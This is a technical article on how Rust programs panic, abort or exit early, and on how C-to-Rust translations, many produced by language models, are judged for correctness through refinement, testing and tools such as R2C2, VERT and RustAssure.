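# Panics, aborts and early exits in judging Rust translations of C

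## How Rust programs stop, and why a safe translation can still fail

C-to-Rust translation converts existing C programs into Rust, a newer systems language whose compiler rules out most of the memory errors that C allows. Large language models now do much of this work. DARPA, the US defense research agency, funds a program to automate it called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust). The goal stated in DARPA's *TRACTOR* is code as good as a skilled Rust developer would write, free of the whole class of memory-safety vulnerabilities found in C. Translations are usually judged by whether the Rust compiles without any code marked `unsafe`, the keyword that permits operations the compiler cannot check, and often by whether it passes some tests as well. Safety-based acceptance means accepting a translation because it compiles without unsafe code or shows no memory error, with or without tests.

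Intel, which takes part in TRACTOR, published a case in August 2026 that shows how far this standard reaches. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) describe using Intel's translation tool IDEAS with the model Claude Opus 4.6 to translate the command-line example program of libgit2, a C library for the version-control system git. About 112,000 lines of C became about 116,000 lines of Rust. The tool processed about 4,600 functions, data structures and global variables at an average of 55 cents each, or roughly $2,500 in total. The whole program built with `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` in every module, which turns any use of `unsafe` into a compile error.

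`git help` then worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately on any file. The crash was a panic, Rust's response to a failed runtime check or an explicit panic call. It happened because the program compared the memory addresses of two structures instead of their contents, so the result was always false. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as an agent in a code editor, found the faulty line, which was memory-safe, and replaced it with another memory-safe line.

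The translation had also left several file-system functions as stubs, with a signature but no working body. The object database, where git keeps file contents and history, lacked `writestream` and several other functions. Repairing all the faults took about $6.50 and 8 person-hours over four sessions. After that, the program ran libgit2's benchmark script without crashing, and `git blame` gave bit-exact results on git's own repository.

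That repair took little work, though the bit-exact check covered only one command on one repository. Arvinte and Cornelius deliberately made the case hard by keeping libgit2's test suite out of the translation, to find out whether a developer could repair the result afterwards. The model had only compiler messages to guide it, and a stub compiles easily. Still, the translation that crashed was already free of unsafe code, and only running the program revealed that it did not work.

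### What memory safety covers

Rust is meant to remove undefined behavior (UB), meaning operations for which the C standard places no requirement on what the program does. The standard example is reading past the end of an array. In Brown University's *Unrecoverable Errors with panic!*, a chapter in an edition of the main Rust textbook, a program tries to read index 99 of a three-element list. In C, the read may return whatever bytes are at that location in memory, which an attacker who controls the index can use to extract data. The Rust program stops with the message "index out of bounds: the len is 3 but the index is 99".

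Writing past the end of a buffer is worse, because it can change other variables. Wallach (2026), who manages TRACTOR, showed a small C password checker in a keynote. It copies the user's input into an 8-byte buffer, and a long input overwrites the variable that records whether the password was right. Google's Gemini translated it into Rust that holds the input in a string of any length, so a long input overwrites nothing and the program has no need to stop. In the C version, even the correct password writes one byte too many, because it has eight characters and C adds a zero byte to mark the end. The correct password is therefore a UB input, meaning one on which the C program reaches undefined behavior, although on most machines the program would probably still print its welcome message. A translation has to preserve the C program's result on defined inputs, which are those on which the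 C program runs without undefined behavior.

Safe Rust guarantees protection against such errors. According to Arvinte and Cornelius, if a program and all its dependencies compile without `unsafe`, the program has spatial and temporal memory safety (no access outside an object, none after its memory is freed) and thread safety. The guarantee covers only these properties. The Rust Project's *What Unsafe Rust Can Do* lists overflowing an integer, aborting the program and deleting the production database among the things that count as safe. The Rust Project's *Behavior not considered unsafe* adds that logic errors in safe code may lead to panics, incorrect results, aborts and programs that never finish.

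So the `git blame` crash did not violate any of Rust's guarantees. It was a wrong stop, meaning a panic, abort or early exit on a defined input where the C program does not stop in that way.

### How a panic works

When a program panics, it first runs the panic hook, a function that by default prints the panic message and source location to standard error. It then normally unwinds the stack. The Rust Project's *Panic* describes this as moving back through the functions still in progress and running the destructor, or cleanup code, of each live object that has one. This closes files and releases locks, much as if the functions had returned.

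Unwinding affects only the thread that panicked. If that is the main thread, the process ends with exit status 101, according to the Rust Project's *Macro panic*. If it is any other thread, only that thread ends. Another thread that waits for it with `join` receives an error value instead of a result, as the Rust Project's *std/thread/mod.rs* explains. A program that never calls `join`, or ignores what `join` returns, can therefore finish with status 0 even though a worker thread panicked.

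The most direct of several ways to start a panic is to call `panic!`, which the documentation reserves for bugs. For failures that a programmer can anticipate, Rust has the type `Result`, which holds either a value or an error. C functions commonly report failure through a return value such as -1 or a null pointer. A translator who replaces that return value with a panic makes the program stop where the C function would have reported the failure to its caller.

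`unwrap` is a less visible source of panics. Rust represents a value that may be missing as an `Option`, which is either `Some(value)` or `None`. On an `Option`, `unwrap` returns the value if there is one and otherwise calls `panic!`, according to the definition quoted in burntsushi's *Using unwrap() in Rust is Okay*. On a `Result`, it panics if the result is an error. It is an easy way to get past the type checker when translating a C pointer that might be null.

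The remaining sources of panics are ordinary-looking operations. Indexing an array or list panics if the index is out of bounds. Integer division by zero panics, and so does dividing the smallest signed integer by -1, because the answer does not fit in the type. According to the Rust Project's *Operator expressions*, the check for this last case stays on even when a build turns overflow checks off.

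### Build profiles

The effect of ordinary overflow, where a sum or product is too large for its type, depends on the build settings. Cargo, Rust's build tool, groups these settings into named profiles, and the Rust Project's *Profiles* lists their defaults. In the `dev` profile, which `cargo build` uses, overflow checks are on and an overflow panics. In the `release` profile they are off, so the number wraps around and the program continues. For example, adding 1 to the largest 32-bit signed integer, 2,147,483,647, gives -2,147,483,648.

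Another setting, `panic`, decides what happens after the hook has run. Both profiles default to `"unwind"`. With `panic = "abort"`, a panic in any thread ends the whole process immediately, without unwinding or running destructors. Developers may choose this to make the program smaller, but a server that used to lose one worker thread on a bad request will then lose every request in progress.

Cargo reads profile settings only from the top-level manifest of the workspace it is building and ignores those in dependencies. Someone who translates a C library into Rust therefore cannot make either choice for the programs that use it.

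### Aborts, early exits and catch_unwind

An abort ends the process immediately, without unwinding or cleanup. A program can abort directly by calling `process::abort`, which on Unix kills the process with the signal SIGABRT. The Rust Project's *Function abort* warns that output still in Rust's buffers is lost, and usually output in C's buffers too, so some of the printed text that a test compares may be missing. A direct abort also skips the panic hook. A panic under `panic = "abort"` does run the hook, and a message on standard error is the main way to tell such a panic from a direct abort.

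An early exit is a call such as `process::exit` that ends the program with a status code the program chooses. That code can be 0, which conventionally means success. No destructors run, but the Rust Project's *Function exit* says that handlers registered with C's `atexit` do. Most Unix systems keep only the lowest eight bits of the code, so `process::exit(0x0100)` returns a status of 256 on Windows but 0 on Linux.

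The function `catch_unwind` runs a piece of code and catches any unwinding panic in it, whether from a bounds check or an explicit call, so that the program can continue. It returns `Ok` with the code's result, or `Err` with the panic's payload. The Rust Project's *Function std::panic::catch_unwind* recommends against using it as a general way to handle errors, but lists calls from C into Rust as a proper use, since a panic must not unwind into C code that is not set up to handle it. The Rust runtime also wraps every program's `main` in `catch_unwind`, according to the Rust Project's notes on how panics work inside the compiler and library.

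`catch_unwind` cannot intercept `process::abort`, `process::exit` or a panic under `panic = "abort"`, because none of these unwinds the stack. If it encounters an exception from another language, such as C++, or a panic from Rust code linked against a different copy of the standard library, Rust does not specify whether the process aborts or `catch_unwind` returns an error.

| Way of stopping | What ends | Status seen from outside | Destructors | `catch_unwind` |
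|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panic in main thread, default settings | Process | 101 | Run for the main thread's stack | Can intercept |
| Panic in another thread, default settings | That thread | Whatever the program later returns, possibly 0 | Run for that thread's stack | Can intercept |
| Panic with `panic = "abort"` | Process | SIGABRT on Unix | None | Cannot intercept |
| `process::abort` | Process | SIGABRT on Unix | None | Cannot intercept |
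| `process::exit(code)` | Process | The chosen code, usually cut to eight bits on Unix | None | Cannot intercept |

After intercepting a panic, the program can return an ordinary value and exit with status 0. The panic hook has already run by then, so a message normally remains on standard error, unless the program has installed its own hook that prints nothing.

### A small example

The C function `mean` sums n integers and divides by n:

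```c
int mean(const int *a, int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        sum += a[i];
    return sum / n;
}
```

A plain translation keeps the same shape:

```rust
fn mean(a: &[i32], n: i32) -> i32 {
    let mut sum: i32 = 0;
    for i in 0..n {
        sum += a[i as usize];
    }
    sum / n
}
```

The type `i32` is a 32-bit signed integer, as `int` is on most current machines. The main change is that the first parameter, a pointer in C, becomes a slice in Rust, which is a pointer together with a length. A C pointer doesn't include a length, and nothing in the language connects `n` with the real size of the array. A Rust programmer starting afresh would probably drop `n` and use the slice's length, but keeping `n` lets the two versions take the same arguments.

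The Rust function can panic in three places, even though it contains no `panic!` or `unwrap`. In every build, Rust checks that the index in `a[i as usize]` is in bounds and applies the division checks to `sum / n`. It checks the addition for overflow in a `dev` build but not in a default `release` build.

### What an acceptance pipeline can detect

A typical pipeline compiles the translation, forbids unsafe code, runs tests and compares the results with those of the C program, though not every project does all of this. In *CRUST-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for C-to-Rust translation, each task supplies the C source, a safe Rust interface to fill in and a set of Rust tests. The translation must compile and then run against the tests.

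The compiler detects very few stops in advance. It rejects an operation if it can work out that the operation must panic. In Code Maven's *Out of bound for arrays*, for example, asking for index 5 of a three-element array gives the error "this operation will panic at runtime". Brown University's example with index 99 is just as certain to fail, but it compiles because it uses a growable vector instead of a fixed array. `mean` also compiles, because its array and `n` are supplied only when the program runs.

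Forbidding unsafe code adds nothing on this point. `panic!`, `process::abort` and `process::exit` are all safe to call.

Tests detect a panic only if they trigger it. Arvinte and Cornelius also translated the 80 C projects in TRACTOR's second evaluation set, some of which have only one test. They had Claude Mythos Preview write new tests for 68 libraries from that set, with instructions to cover every branch and avoid undefined behavior. These tests covered 88% of branches on average, which is good, but they would miss a panic in any branch they didn't reach.

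The build under test may also differ from the one that users get. `cargo test` uses the `dev` profile's settings by default, so it runs `mean` with the overflow check that a release build omits. It also ignores the `panic` setting, because the standard test harness requires unwinding. A suite can therefore report one failed test and continue after a panic that would have ended the shipped program. Early exits are harder to catch than panics. In the GitHub issue *cargo test does not report failures when a test exits the process* (2021), a maintainer explained that the harness cannot prevent a test from ending the whole process. In that case, the process finished with status 0 and no reported failure. Such gaps can make a translation look better than it is, whether by design or by accident.

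The last and most informative step is differential testing, which means running the C and Rust programs on the same inputs and comparing what they do. When tests are available, IDEAS does this one piece at a time. It wraps each translated function so that C code can call it, puts it in place of the original and runs the tests on the mixed program. If a test fails, IDEAS translates that piece again from scratch. Differential testing can reveal a wrong stop because the C program returns and the Rust program does not. The harness has to record exit statuses and signals to detect this, because the printed output may be the same up to the stop, or buffered output may be lost when the program stops.

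The comparison needs a valid C result, however, and the TRACTOR tests check only defined behavior. When an input triggers undefined behavior, the C result can't be used to judge the translation. In a program that mixes C and Rust, it can even make the Rust result unreliable, since the Rust Project's *Behavior considered undefined* warns that undefined behavior in a C function affects the entire program that calls it. Translations have to be judged on those inputs by refinement, which requires every behavior of the translation to be one the original permits, so a panic can be correct.

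## When stopping is the correct translation of the C program

Refinement compares everything the two programs can do. A trace is a record of one run as an outside observer would see it: the input, any output in order, and how the run ended. Beh(P) is the set of all traces that a program P can produce. A Rust translation refines the C program if

Beh(Rust) ⊆ Beh(C)

so that every trace of the Rust program is also a trace of the C program. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, adopt this as their definition of a correct translation, and their tool R2C2 tries to prove it for individual translations.

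Each trace begins with the input, so one can check the inclusion separately for each input. Given the array [2, 4, 9] and n = 3, the C function `mean` has a single trace, which ends by returning 5. If the Rust version panics on this input, its trace ends in a stop. The C program has no such trace, so refinement fails. A panic breaks refinement in the same way on any defined input for which the C program returns.

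A Rust translation may panic on any input that causes UB in the C program. *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language* (Svoboda), a draft from the C committee's study group on the subject, quotes a note in the C standard that lists ending the program with a diagnostic message as one possible result of UB, which fairly describes a Rust panic. *CRIS* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), the proof framework under R2C2, formalizes this freedom by assigning UB the set of all traces. Any set of Rust traces is a subset of that, so panicking, returning 0 and running forever are all correct.

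Refinement therefore permits, but doesn't require, a panic on an input that triggers undefined behavior. It doesn't determine which of the permitted behaviors is best, and *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026), written for the DARPA program, leaves that question open.

### Output that comes before the undefined behavior

If an input triggers undefined behavior, the part of the run before it must still be correct. According to Svoboda, the study group's position is that a program must reach undefined behavior before the standard's requirements lapse. Under a note added in C23, the current version of the standard, anything the program should have printed before the undefined operation must still appear. In one of Svoboda's examples, a program prints an error message if an index is too large and then uses the index anyway. The compiler may not remove the message. Traces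 in CRIS work the same way, since output already produced stays in the trace and only what follows is unconstrained.

A translation can violate this by checking too early. Idiomatic Rust often takes the slice `&a[..n]` before a loop, which panics immediately if `n` exceeds the array's length. Taking the slice first is harmless in `mean` for positive `n`, because the loop reads all `n` elements and prints nothing as it runs. But if a loop prints each element, the C program prints the valid elements before it reads past the end, while the Rust program prints none.

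The problem is worse for search functions, because a C function that returns as soon as it finds a value may never reach the end of the array. If the value turns up before then, the C call is defined even when `n` is too large, and a Rust translation that checks `n` before searching is wrong to stop.

### A program that always aborts

The definition only works if the traces include runs that stop without returning a value. If they include only runs that return one, a Rust program that only calls `process::abort` has an empty Beh. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the program counts as a correct translation of any C program. A test harness that skips runs without a result makes the same mistake, because it compares nothing for this program and so finds no mismatches.

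Kim, Ryu and Hong's definition has this form. Every trace in it ends with a returned value, and they note in a footnote that they omit other endings, "such as divergence and abort". Taken literally, the definition accepts the program that always aborts.

The fuller definition in *CRIS* doesn't settle the matter. It gives a finite trace four possible endings: returning a value, running forever silently, waiting forever for an outside response, and aborting. An abort represents an outside signal, such as a user interrupting the program. This can happen to any program at any moment, so every program has abort traces. If a Rust panic counted as this kind of abort, a panic would satisfy refinement on every input.

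R2C2 nevertheless reports panics as counterexamples, and its appendix partly explains why. Kim, Ryu and Hong compile the Rust code so that panics abort, which removes the unwinding code, and they treat the `unreachable` instruction in compiled code as UB. The Rust compiler places that instruction after a call to a panic function because the call should never return. If R2C2's model of the panic function lets execution continue to `unreachable`, a panicking Rust program has every possible trace. Refinement then correctly fails where the C program is defined and correctly holds where the C program has UB.

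This is an inference, since the paper lists panics among the library functions it models but doesn't spell out the model. R2C2 also has a more direct safeguard: it checks a proposed counterexample by running the compiled Rust program and comparing its result with the C result, so a real crash is visible however the traces are defined.

A comparison harness can avoid the problem by treating "returned 5", "exited with status 1", "killed by SIGABRT" and "still running at the time limit" as different endings. A translation that always aborts then has traces to compare, and those traces fail the comparison.

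### Which C operations permit a stop

Annex J.2 of the C standard lists undefined behaviors, and CMU SEI's *CC. Undefined Behavior* reproduces the list with coding rules for avoiding them. Most stops in translated code come from a few operations.

| C operation | Status in C | Correct Rust behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Signed overflow | UB | Anything, including a panic |
| Unsigned overflow | Defined, wraps around | Wrap; a panic is a wrong stop |
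| Access outside an array | UB | Anything, including a panic |
| Dereferencing a null pointer | UB | Anything, including a panic |
| Passing or testing a null pointer | Defined | Do what the C code does |
| Integer division by zero, or `INT_MIN / -1` | UB | Anything, including a panic |
| Failed `malloc` or `calloc` | Defined, returns null | Handle the failure as the C code does |
| `exit(s)` | Defined stop with status s | Stop with the same status and output |
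| `abort()` or a failed `assert` | Defined stop, with a message for `assert` | Stop in the same way |

**Overflow.** A Rust translation may panic on signed overflow, which is undefined behavior in C, but it must reproduce the wrapping of unsigned overflow, even though the two look identical in the source. In Svoboda's example, `(x * 4) / 4`, if `x` is an unsigned 32-bit integer holding 2,000,000,000, the product wraps to 3,705,032,704 and the result is 926,258,176. A C program may depend on this wrapping, as hash functions and checksums do. A direct Rust translation gives the same result in a default release build but panics in a dev build, so the translator has to write `x.wrapping_mul(4)`.

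Multiplying small unsigned values can also cause signed overflow, which is undefined behavior (UB). C converts 16-bit unsigned values to `int` before multiplying them, so 65,535 times 65,535 overflows on most machines.

A correct panic can also differ from what the programmer intended. Svoboda describes a common attempt to guard against overflow, `if (x + 1 > x) x++;`. When `x` is the largest `int`, `x + 1` overflows. A Rust translation that panics there is correct by refinement, although the programmer clearly wanted to leave `x` unchanged.

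**Array accesses.** C doesn't check array bounds because checking takes time and the implementation would have to track every array's size. Svoboda adds that if the standard required a stop, writing to element 24 of a five-element array would become a valid way to exit a program. Currently, C programmers can't rely on that write to end the program, and a translation may panic or not.

However, bounds errors in Rust don't always correspond to bounds errors in C. *C-to-Rust Fallacy* (2026) describes how the translator C2SaferRust replaces `strcpy` with Rust's `copy_from_slice`, which panics unless the source and destination have the same length. Copying a short string into a larger buffer is ordinary, defined behavior in C, so this translation can panic on inputs that fit well within the buffer.

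**Null pointers.** Dereferencing a null pointer in C is UB, but passing or checking one is not. The C library libcsv has a function that sets a field if its pointer argument isn't null and otherwise does nothing. *RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) shows a GPT-4o translation in which that argument is a Rust reference, which can never be null. Callers that might have no object to pass must therefore skip the call. If a translated caller instead uses `unwrap` to get the object, the program panics when there is none, whereas the C program carried on.

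Rust's checks on integer division closely match the cases that are undefined in C. These include the remainder `INT_MIN % -1`, even though its mathematical value is 0. According to Svoboda, C99 left this case undefined by implication and C11 made it explicitly undefined, so a Rust panic on it is correct.

When C code stops by calling `exit`, `abort` or `assert`, a correct translation must stop in the same way. The search tool `grep`, for example, exits with status 1 when it finds no match and 2 when an error occurs, and shell scripts depend on the difference. A translation that panics in either case exits with status 101 instead.

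A failed C `assert` prints the expression with its file and line and then aborts, while Rust's `assert!` panics. A test can reasonably require the translation to match the exit status and print a diagnostic, but not to match the text exactly, because the file names and line numbers will differ in any translation. If the C program is compiled with `NDEBUG` defined, its assertions are removed and it continues past a false one, so a Rust version that stops there may be wrong.

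Whether a C program has UB also depends on how it is built. An implementation may define behavior that the C standard leaves undefined, and Svoboda notes that some implementations do so for signed overflow, out-of-bounds writes and null dereferences. For example, the GCC and Clang option `-fwrapv` makes signed overflow wrap, so in a project that relies on this option, inputs that cause signed overflow have defined behavior instead of UB. Anyone judging the translation therefore needs the C program's compiler flags.

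A correct panic can still cause problems in a partly translated program. *C-to-Rust Fallacy* treats a panic that crosses from Rust into C code as new undefined behavior. If the C program already has undefined behavior on that input, the translation still refines it, since any behavior was permitted, but the translation has lost the safety that motivated it. Recent versions of Rust instead abort the process when a panic reaches an ordinary C boundary.

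### The inputs of mean

These rules are enough to classify every input of `mean`. The table assumes that the Rust slice covers exactly the C array.

| Array | n | C program | Rust, dev build | Rust, release build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 4, 9] | 3 | Returns 5 | Returns 5 | Returns 5 |
| [2, 4, 9] | -2 | Returns 0 | Returns 0 | Returns 0 |
| [2, 4, 9] | 0 | UB, division by zero | Panics | Panics |
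| [2, 4, 9] | 4 | UB, read past the end | Panics | Panics |
| [2147483647, 1] | 2 | UB, signed overflow | Panics | Returns -1073741824 |
| [-1, 2147483647, 1] | 3 | Returns 715827882 | Returns 715827882 | Returns 715827882 |

The plain translation refines the C function in both builds. Each of its three possible panics happens only on an input that causes undefined behavior in C. The two builds handle overflow differently, and both are correct. The check for `INT_MIN / -1` never fires, because the loop doesn't run when `n` is negative and the sum stays 0.

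A neater translation is most likely to go wrong when `n` is negative. A negative `n` makes little sense for an average, but the C function returns 0 for it, so the behaviour is defined. In Rust, `a[..n as usize]` converts -2 to an enormous number and panics when it should return 0.

In the last row, the order of additions matters. If the elements are added from left to right, every partial sum fits in an `int`. A translation that adds the last two elements first, as a parallel version might, overflows and panics in a dev build.

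If `mean` used unsigned integers, overflow would be defined. The elements 4,294,967,295 and 1 would sum to 0, so the C program would compute a mean of 0 and the dev build's panic would be incorrect.

### What R2C2 proved

Kim, Ryu and Hong tested R2C2 on 519 small C programs, which average 13.3 lines and have at most 154. Most implement standard algorithms on numbers, arrays and strings. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol translated each program into Rust, with a prompt that asked for safe, idiomatic code.

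No formal description of C and Rust defines the behavior of both in the same terms. R2C2 therefore compiles both programs to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that the usual C and Rust compilers share, and proves refinement there. An AI agent first matches the arguments, for instance a C pointer and length with a Rust slice, and records that both represent the same list. Another agent then writes a proof that follows the two programs side by side, with an invariant for each loop that holds at the start of every iteration. The proof assistant Rocq checks the proof, so users don't have to trust the agent that wrote it, though they do have to trust the models of LLVM IR and of the library functions.

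R2C2 proved 486 of the 519 translations correct, gave counterexamples for 26 and failed on 7, all because of language features it doesn't support. Excluding the failures, a translation took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. R2C2 also handled somewhat larger code, validating the functions that read and write files in a 312-line image library in 12.6 and 7.0 hours.

A proof of this kind covers loops of any length, which testing cannot do, but only for the inputs that the user allows. These were chosen by hand for each program from a few options, such as "positive integer" or "nonempty list". The way arguments are matched can narrow the inputs further. If R2C2 treats the array and `n` in `mean` as one list, `n` always equals the array's length, so the proof doesn't cover n = -2, and a translation that panics there could still count as proved.

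### The three genuine counterexamples

Only 3 of the 26 counterexamples turned out to be real errors when examined by hand, and all three were stops on defined inputs. That is a small number from short programs, but it suggests that wrong stops are among the errors that remain once a capable model gets the ordinary results right.

One of the three requires a string of 2³² + 3 characters, a little over 4 GB. The C program stores the string's length in an `int`, which keeps only the low 32 bits, so `n` becomes 3. It allocates an array of 4 elements, copies 3 characters and returns. The Rust program also computes 3 and allocates 4 elements, but then loops over the whole string. At the fourth character it tries to write to index 4, which is out of bounds, and panics.

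The C program's behavior on this input is defined. Converting a number too large for `int` to that type is implementation-defined in C, so the compiler must choose a result and document it, and Clang keeps the low bits. The panic is therefore a wrong stop, even though the C program's answer ignores nearly the entire string. A reviewer might reasonably prefer the panic, but that would be a decision to change the program and should be recorded that way in the acceptance record.

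The other two errors have a common cause. When the program can't get memory, `calloc` in the C version returns null, but `vec!` in the Rust version stops the program.

### Why 23 counterexamples were false

Of the 23 false counterexamples, 20 came from signed overflow and 3 from accesses beyond a row of a two-dimensional array. In each case the C source has undefined behavior that the compiled C code doesn't have.

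One C program creates a table with `sum + 1` columns. If `sum` is `INT_MAX`, the addition overflows, which is UB. Clang happened to compile it as an addition that wraps to `INT_MIN`. The compiled C code then treats those 32 bits as an unsigned number and allocates 2³¹ columns. The compiled Rust code also wraps to `INT_MIN`, but it keeps the sign when it widens the number to 64 bits. The result is 18,446,744,071,562,067,968 columns, and `vec!` panics because no vector can be that large. R2C2 reported a difference because the C program continued and the Rust program panicked, but the panic is correct when judged against the C source, where the overflow is UB.

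Clang did nothing wrong either. A compiler only has to produce code that refines its source, so on a UB input it may pick any behavior it likes, including a perfectly ordinary one. Written out, the relations are

Beh(compiled Rust) ⊆ Beh(compiled C) ⊆ Beh(C source).

If R2C2 proves the left-hand inclusion and the C compiler is correct, the compiled Rust program refines the C source. If the inclusion fails, the Rust program may still do only what the source permits, so a person needs to look at the counterexamples. R2C2 runs the compiled C code in a mode that detects UB before it accepts a counterexample, but it can't find UB that the compiler has already removed.

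Ordinary differential testing has the same weakness. An input may trigger undefined behavior in the C program even if the executable prints a sensible number, so the harness needs a separate way to detect undefined behavior.

### How VERT and RustAssure judged the same translations

*VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter criterion, under which two functions are equivalent if, for all inputs, neither crashes and their outputs are identical. The tool compiles the C program to WebAssembly, a portable low-level format, and mechanically converts that into Rust, which is hard to read but serves as a reference. It then compares the model's translation with the reference, first on random inputs and then with a model checker, which covers all inputs of limited size. A crash on either side counts as a counterexample. Taken literally, this definition means that a C program that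 calls `abort` on purpose has no correct translation.

Kim, Ryu and Hong ran VERT on their 519 translations. It validated 158, gave counterexamples for 132 and produced no result for 229. Of those counterexamples, 120 were against translations that R2C2 had proved correct, about a quarter of all the proved ones. None of the 120 was genuine:

- 65 used invalid inputs, such as an array together with a length that didn't match it. For `mean`, this would be three elements and n = 4.
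- 32 came from demanding equal outputs, for example when the C program has UB and the Rust program panics.
- 23 came from faulty preprocessing that changed the program before the comparison, for example by replacing 64-bit floating-point numbers with 32-bit ones.

The 32 could arise from integer overflow. Integer addition in WebAssembly always wraps, so the reference version of `mean` returns -1073741824 for the overflowing input in the table. A Rust version with overflow checks panics on that input, so VERT would report a counterexample against a correct translation.

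False counterexamples of this type can affect later translation attempts as well as the success rate. VERT can include counterexamples in the next prompt, with an instruction to match the original program's output on them. When the counterexample is false, following that instruction means removing a permitted panic and reproducing whatever number the compiled C code happened to give.

Bai and Palit's RustAssure runs the C function and its Rust translation on symbols instead of concrete values, which yields a formula for each returned value, and measures how much the formulas differ. Bai and Palit acknowledge that it can raise false alarms when the C code has a memory bug that the Rust code lacks. RustAssure records the formulas at the end of the function, which a run that panics never reaches, so the tool would show a wrong stop only indirectly, if at all.

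In Kim, Ryu and Hong's comparison, RustAssure validated 147 translations, reported differences for 74 and produced no result for 298. R2C2 had proved 68 of those 74. The researchers traced some of these 68 reports to causes other than UB, including mismatched arguments and formulas left incomplete by a timeout.

Neither tool produced a valid counterexample for any of the three real errors. VERT followed each loop for at most 14 iterations and RustAssure used arrays of 100 elements, so neither could test a string of four billion characters. Each tool also validated 5 of the 23 translations with false counterexamples. The paper attributes this to limited inputs, since neither tool tried extreme values such as `INT_MAX`.

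### Whether a failed allocation should count

The two `calloc` cases are the hardest to score. Strictly, they are errors, because a failed `calloc` is defined behavior in C and the Rust program stops instead of returning. Kim, Ryu and Hong acknowledge that such a translation could still count as correct, since `vec!` is the idiomatic way to allocate memory in Rust and allocation rarely fails in practice. They suggest that R2C2 could model allocation as never failing.

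When an allocation fails in Rust, the result depends on the reason. Requesting more memory than a vector can ever hold causes a panic, so a tester can trigger this failure without exhausting the machine's memory by asking for 2⁶³ bytes. If the request is within the limit but the system doesn't have enough memory, a normal Rust program prints a message and aborts by default, according to Rust's *Function handle_alloc_error*, and `catch_unwind` can't intercept the abort. Programs built without the standard library panic instead.

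Leniency is most justified when the C program ignores the possibility of failure. In the paper's example, the C function stores the result of `calloc` in a structure and returns the structure without checking whether the allocation failed. If the caller then writes through the null pointer, the C program has undefined behavior, and a Rust program that stopped slightly earlier is still correct as long as no output was due between the two points.

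Other C code recovers from a failed allocation or reports it. When libcsv can't enlarge its buffer, it halves the amount of extra memory it asks for and tries again. If that amount reaches zero, it sets an error status and returns -1. A Rust translation that grows a vector in the usual way would end the whole program at the first failed allocation. The translator can avoid this by using `try_reserve`, which returns an error instead.

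Stopping the program is sometimes the faithful translation. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) compares two translations of a function called `xrealloc`. When allocation fails, the translation from the tool TranslationGym panics, and the one from C2SaferRust returns a null pointer. The null pointer is considered better there because it avoids a panic. By convention, however, a C function with this name ends the program when memory runs out, so its callers don't have to check for null. If the original followed that convention, returning null is incorrect, and the panic is wrong only in its exit status and message.

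Whether a stop in the Rust program counts as an error should depend on what the C program does with the null pointer. If the C program checks for null and recovers, a Rust program that stops has lost a working feature, so the stop should count as an error. If every caller would have dereferenced the pointer anyway, the stop should not count. For a library whose callers are unknown, the null result is part of the interface, so the stop counts as an error.

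## Whether to stop or carry on when the C behavior is undefined

On a UB input, refinement permits the Rust program to do anything, so someone has to choose. A translator can let the program panic, return an error as a `Result`, substitute a value and continue, or reproduce what the compiled C program happens to do. For the UB inputs of `mean`, the options look like this:

| Array | n | Panic | Return an error | Substitute a value | Reproduce the compiled C |
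|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 4, 9] | 0 | Panics | `Err` | 0 | Dies on x86, usually 0 on 64-bit ARM |
| [2, 4, 9] | 4 | Panics | `Err` | 3, if the missing element counts as 0 | Depends on what follows the array in memory |
| [2147483647, 1] | 2 | Panics | `Err` | 1073741824, from a 64-bit sum | Usually -1073741824 |

Panicking takes no effort, since the plain translation already does it in a dev build. Returning an error takes a few changes:

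```rust
fn mean(a: &[i32], n: i32) -> Result<i32, &'static str> {
    let mut sum: i32 = 0;
    for i in 0..n {
        let x = a.get(i as usize).ok_or("n exceeds the array")?;
        sum = sum.checked_add(*x).ok_or("sum overflows")?;
    }
    sum.checked_div(n).ok_or("division by zero")
}
```

For n = -2 this still returns `Ok(0)`, matching the C function. The best argument for returning an error is that the caller usually has more context for deciding what to do next. A spreadsheet can leave a cell blank when `n` is 0, while a medical device may need to sound an alarm. But every caller then has to handle the error, and C callers can't read a Rust `Result`. The function also can't signal failure through its C return value, because every `int` is a possible mean.

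Substituting a value keeps the program running, and sometimes the substitute is better than anything the C program would have produced. With a 64-bit sum, the overflow in the last row disappears and the function returns the true mean. The result of 3 in the second row is worse, because the mean of the three real elements is 5 and nobody would have reason to suspect that 3 is wrong.

Reproducing what the compiled C does suits people who depend on the existing executable, even where the C standard leaves its behavior undefined. For example, if a program computes checksums with signed integers that have always wrapped, files on disk already contain the wrapped values, and a translation that panics on overflow can't verify them. Rust's `wrapping_add` reproduces the wrapping exactly. Safe Rust can't reproduce out-of-bounds reads, however, and an unsafe translation that did would bring the vulnerability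 back.

### A missing argument

Wallach's *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* compares two translations of a one-line C program that prints "Hello, " followed by its first argument, `argv[1]`. If the user gives no argument, `argv[1]` is a null pointer, and printing it as a string is undefined behavior.

The mechanical translator c2rust produces unsafe Rust that passes the same null pointer to the same C `printf`. Wallach calls this version bug-for-bug compatible and says it will crash if the argument is missing. The handwritten version substitutes an empty string and prints "Hello, ".

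The c2rust version may not crash, though. The GNU C library normally prints "(null)" for a null string, so on most Linux systems both the C program and this translation would print a greeting to "(null)". With another C library, they might crash. A translation that reproduces the compiled C therefore reproduces the behavior of a particular library on a particular system.

Falling back to an empty string is harmless in a greeting but could be disastrous in a tool that deletes the contents of a named directory. Gemini's translation of Wallach's password checker has a safer fallback. If the password is missing, the program returns without printing anything, as it does for a wrong password, so nobody gets in by leaving it out.

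All three Rust programs also have a fault unrelated to undefined behavior. They call `std::env::args`, which panics if an argument isn't valid Unicode. The C greeting program prints the bytes of such a name, so the Rust programs shouldn't panic on it.

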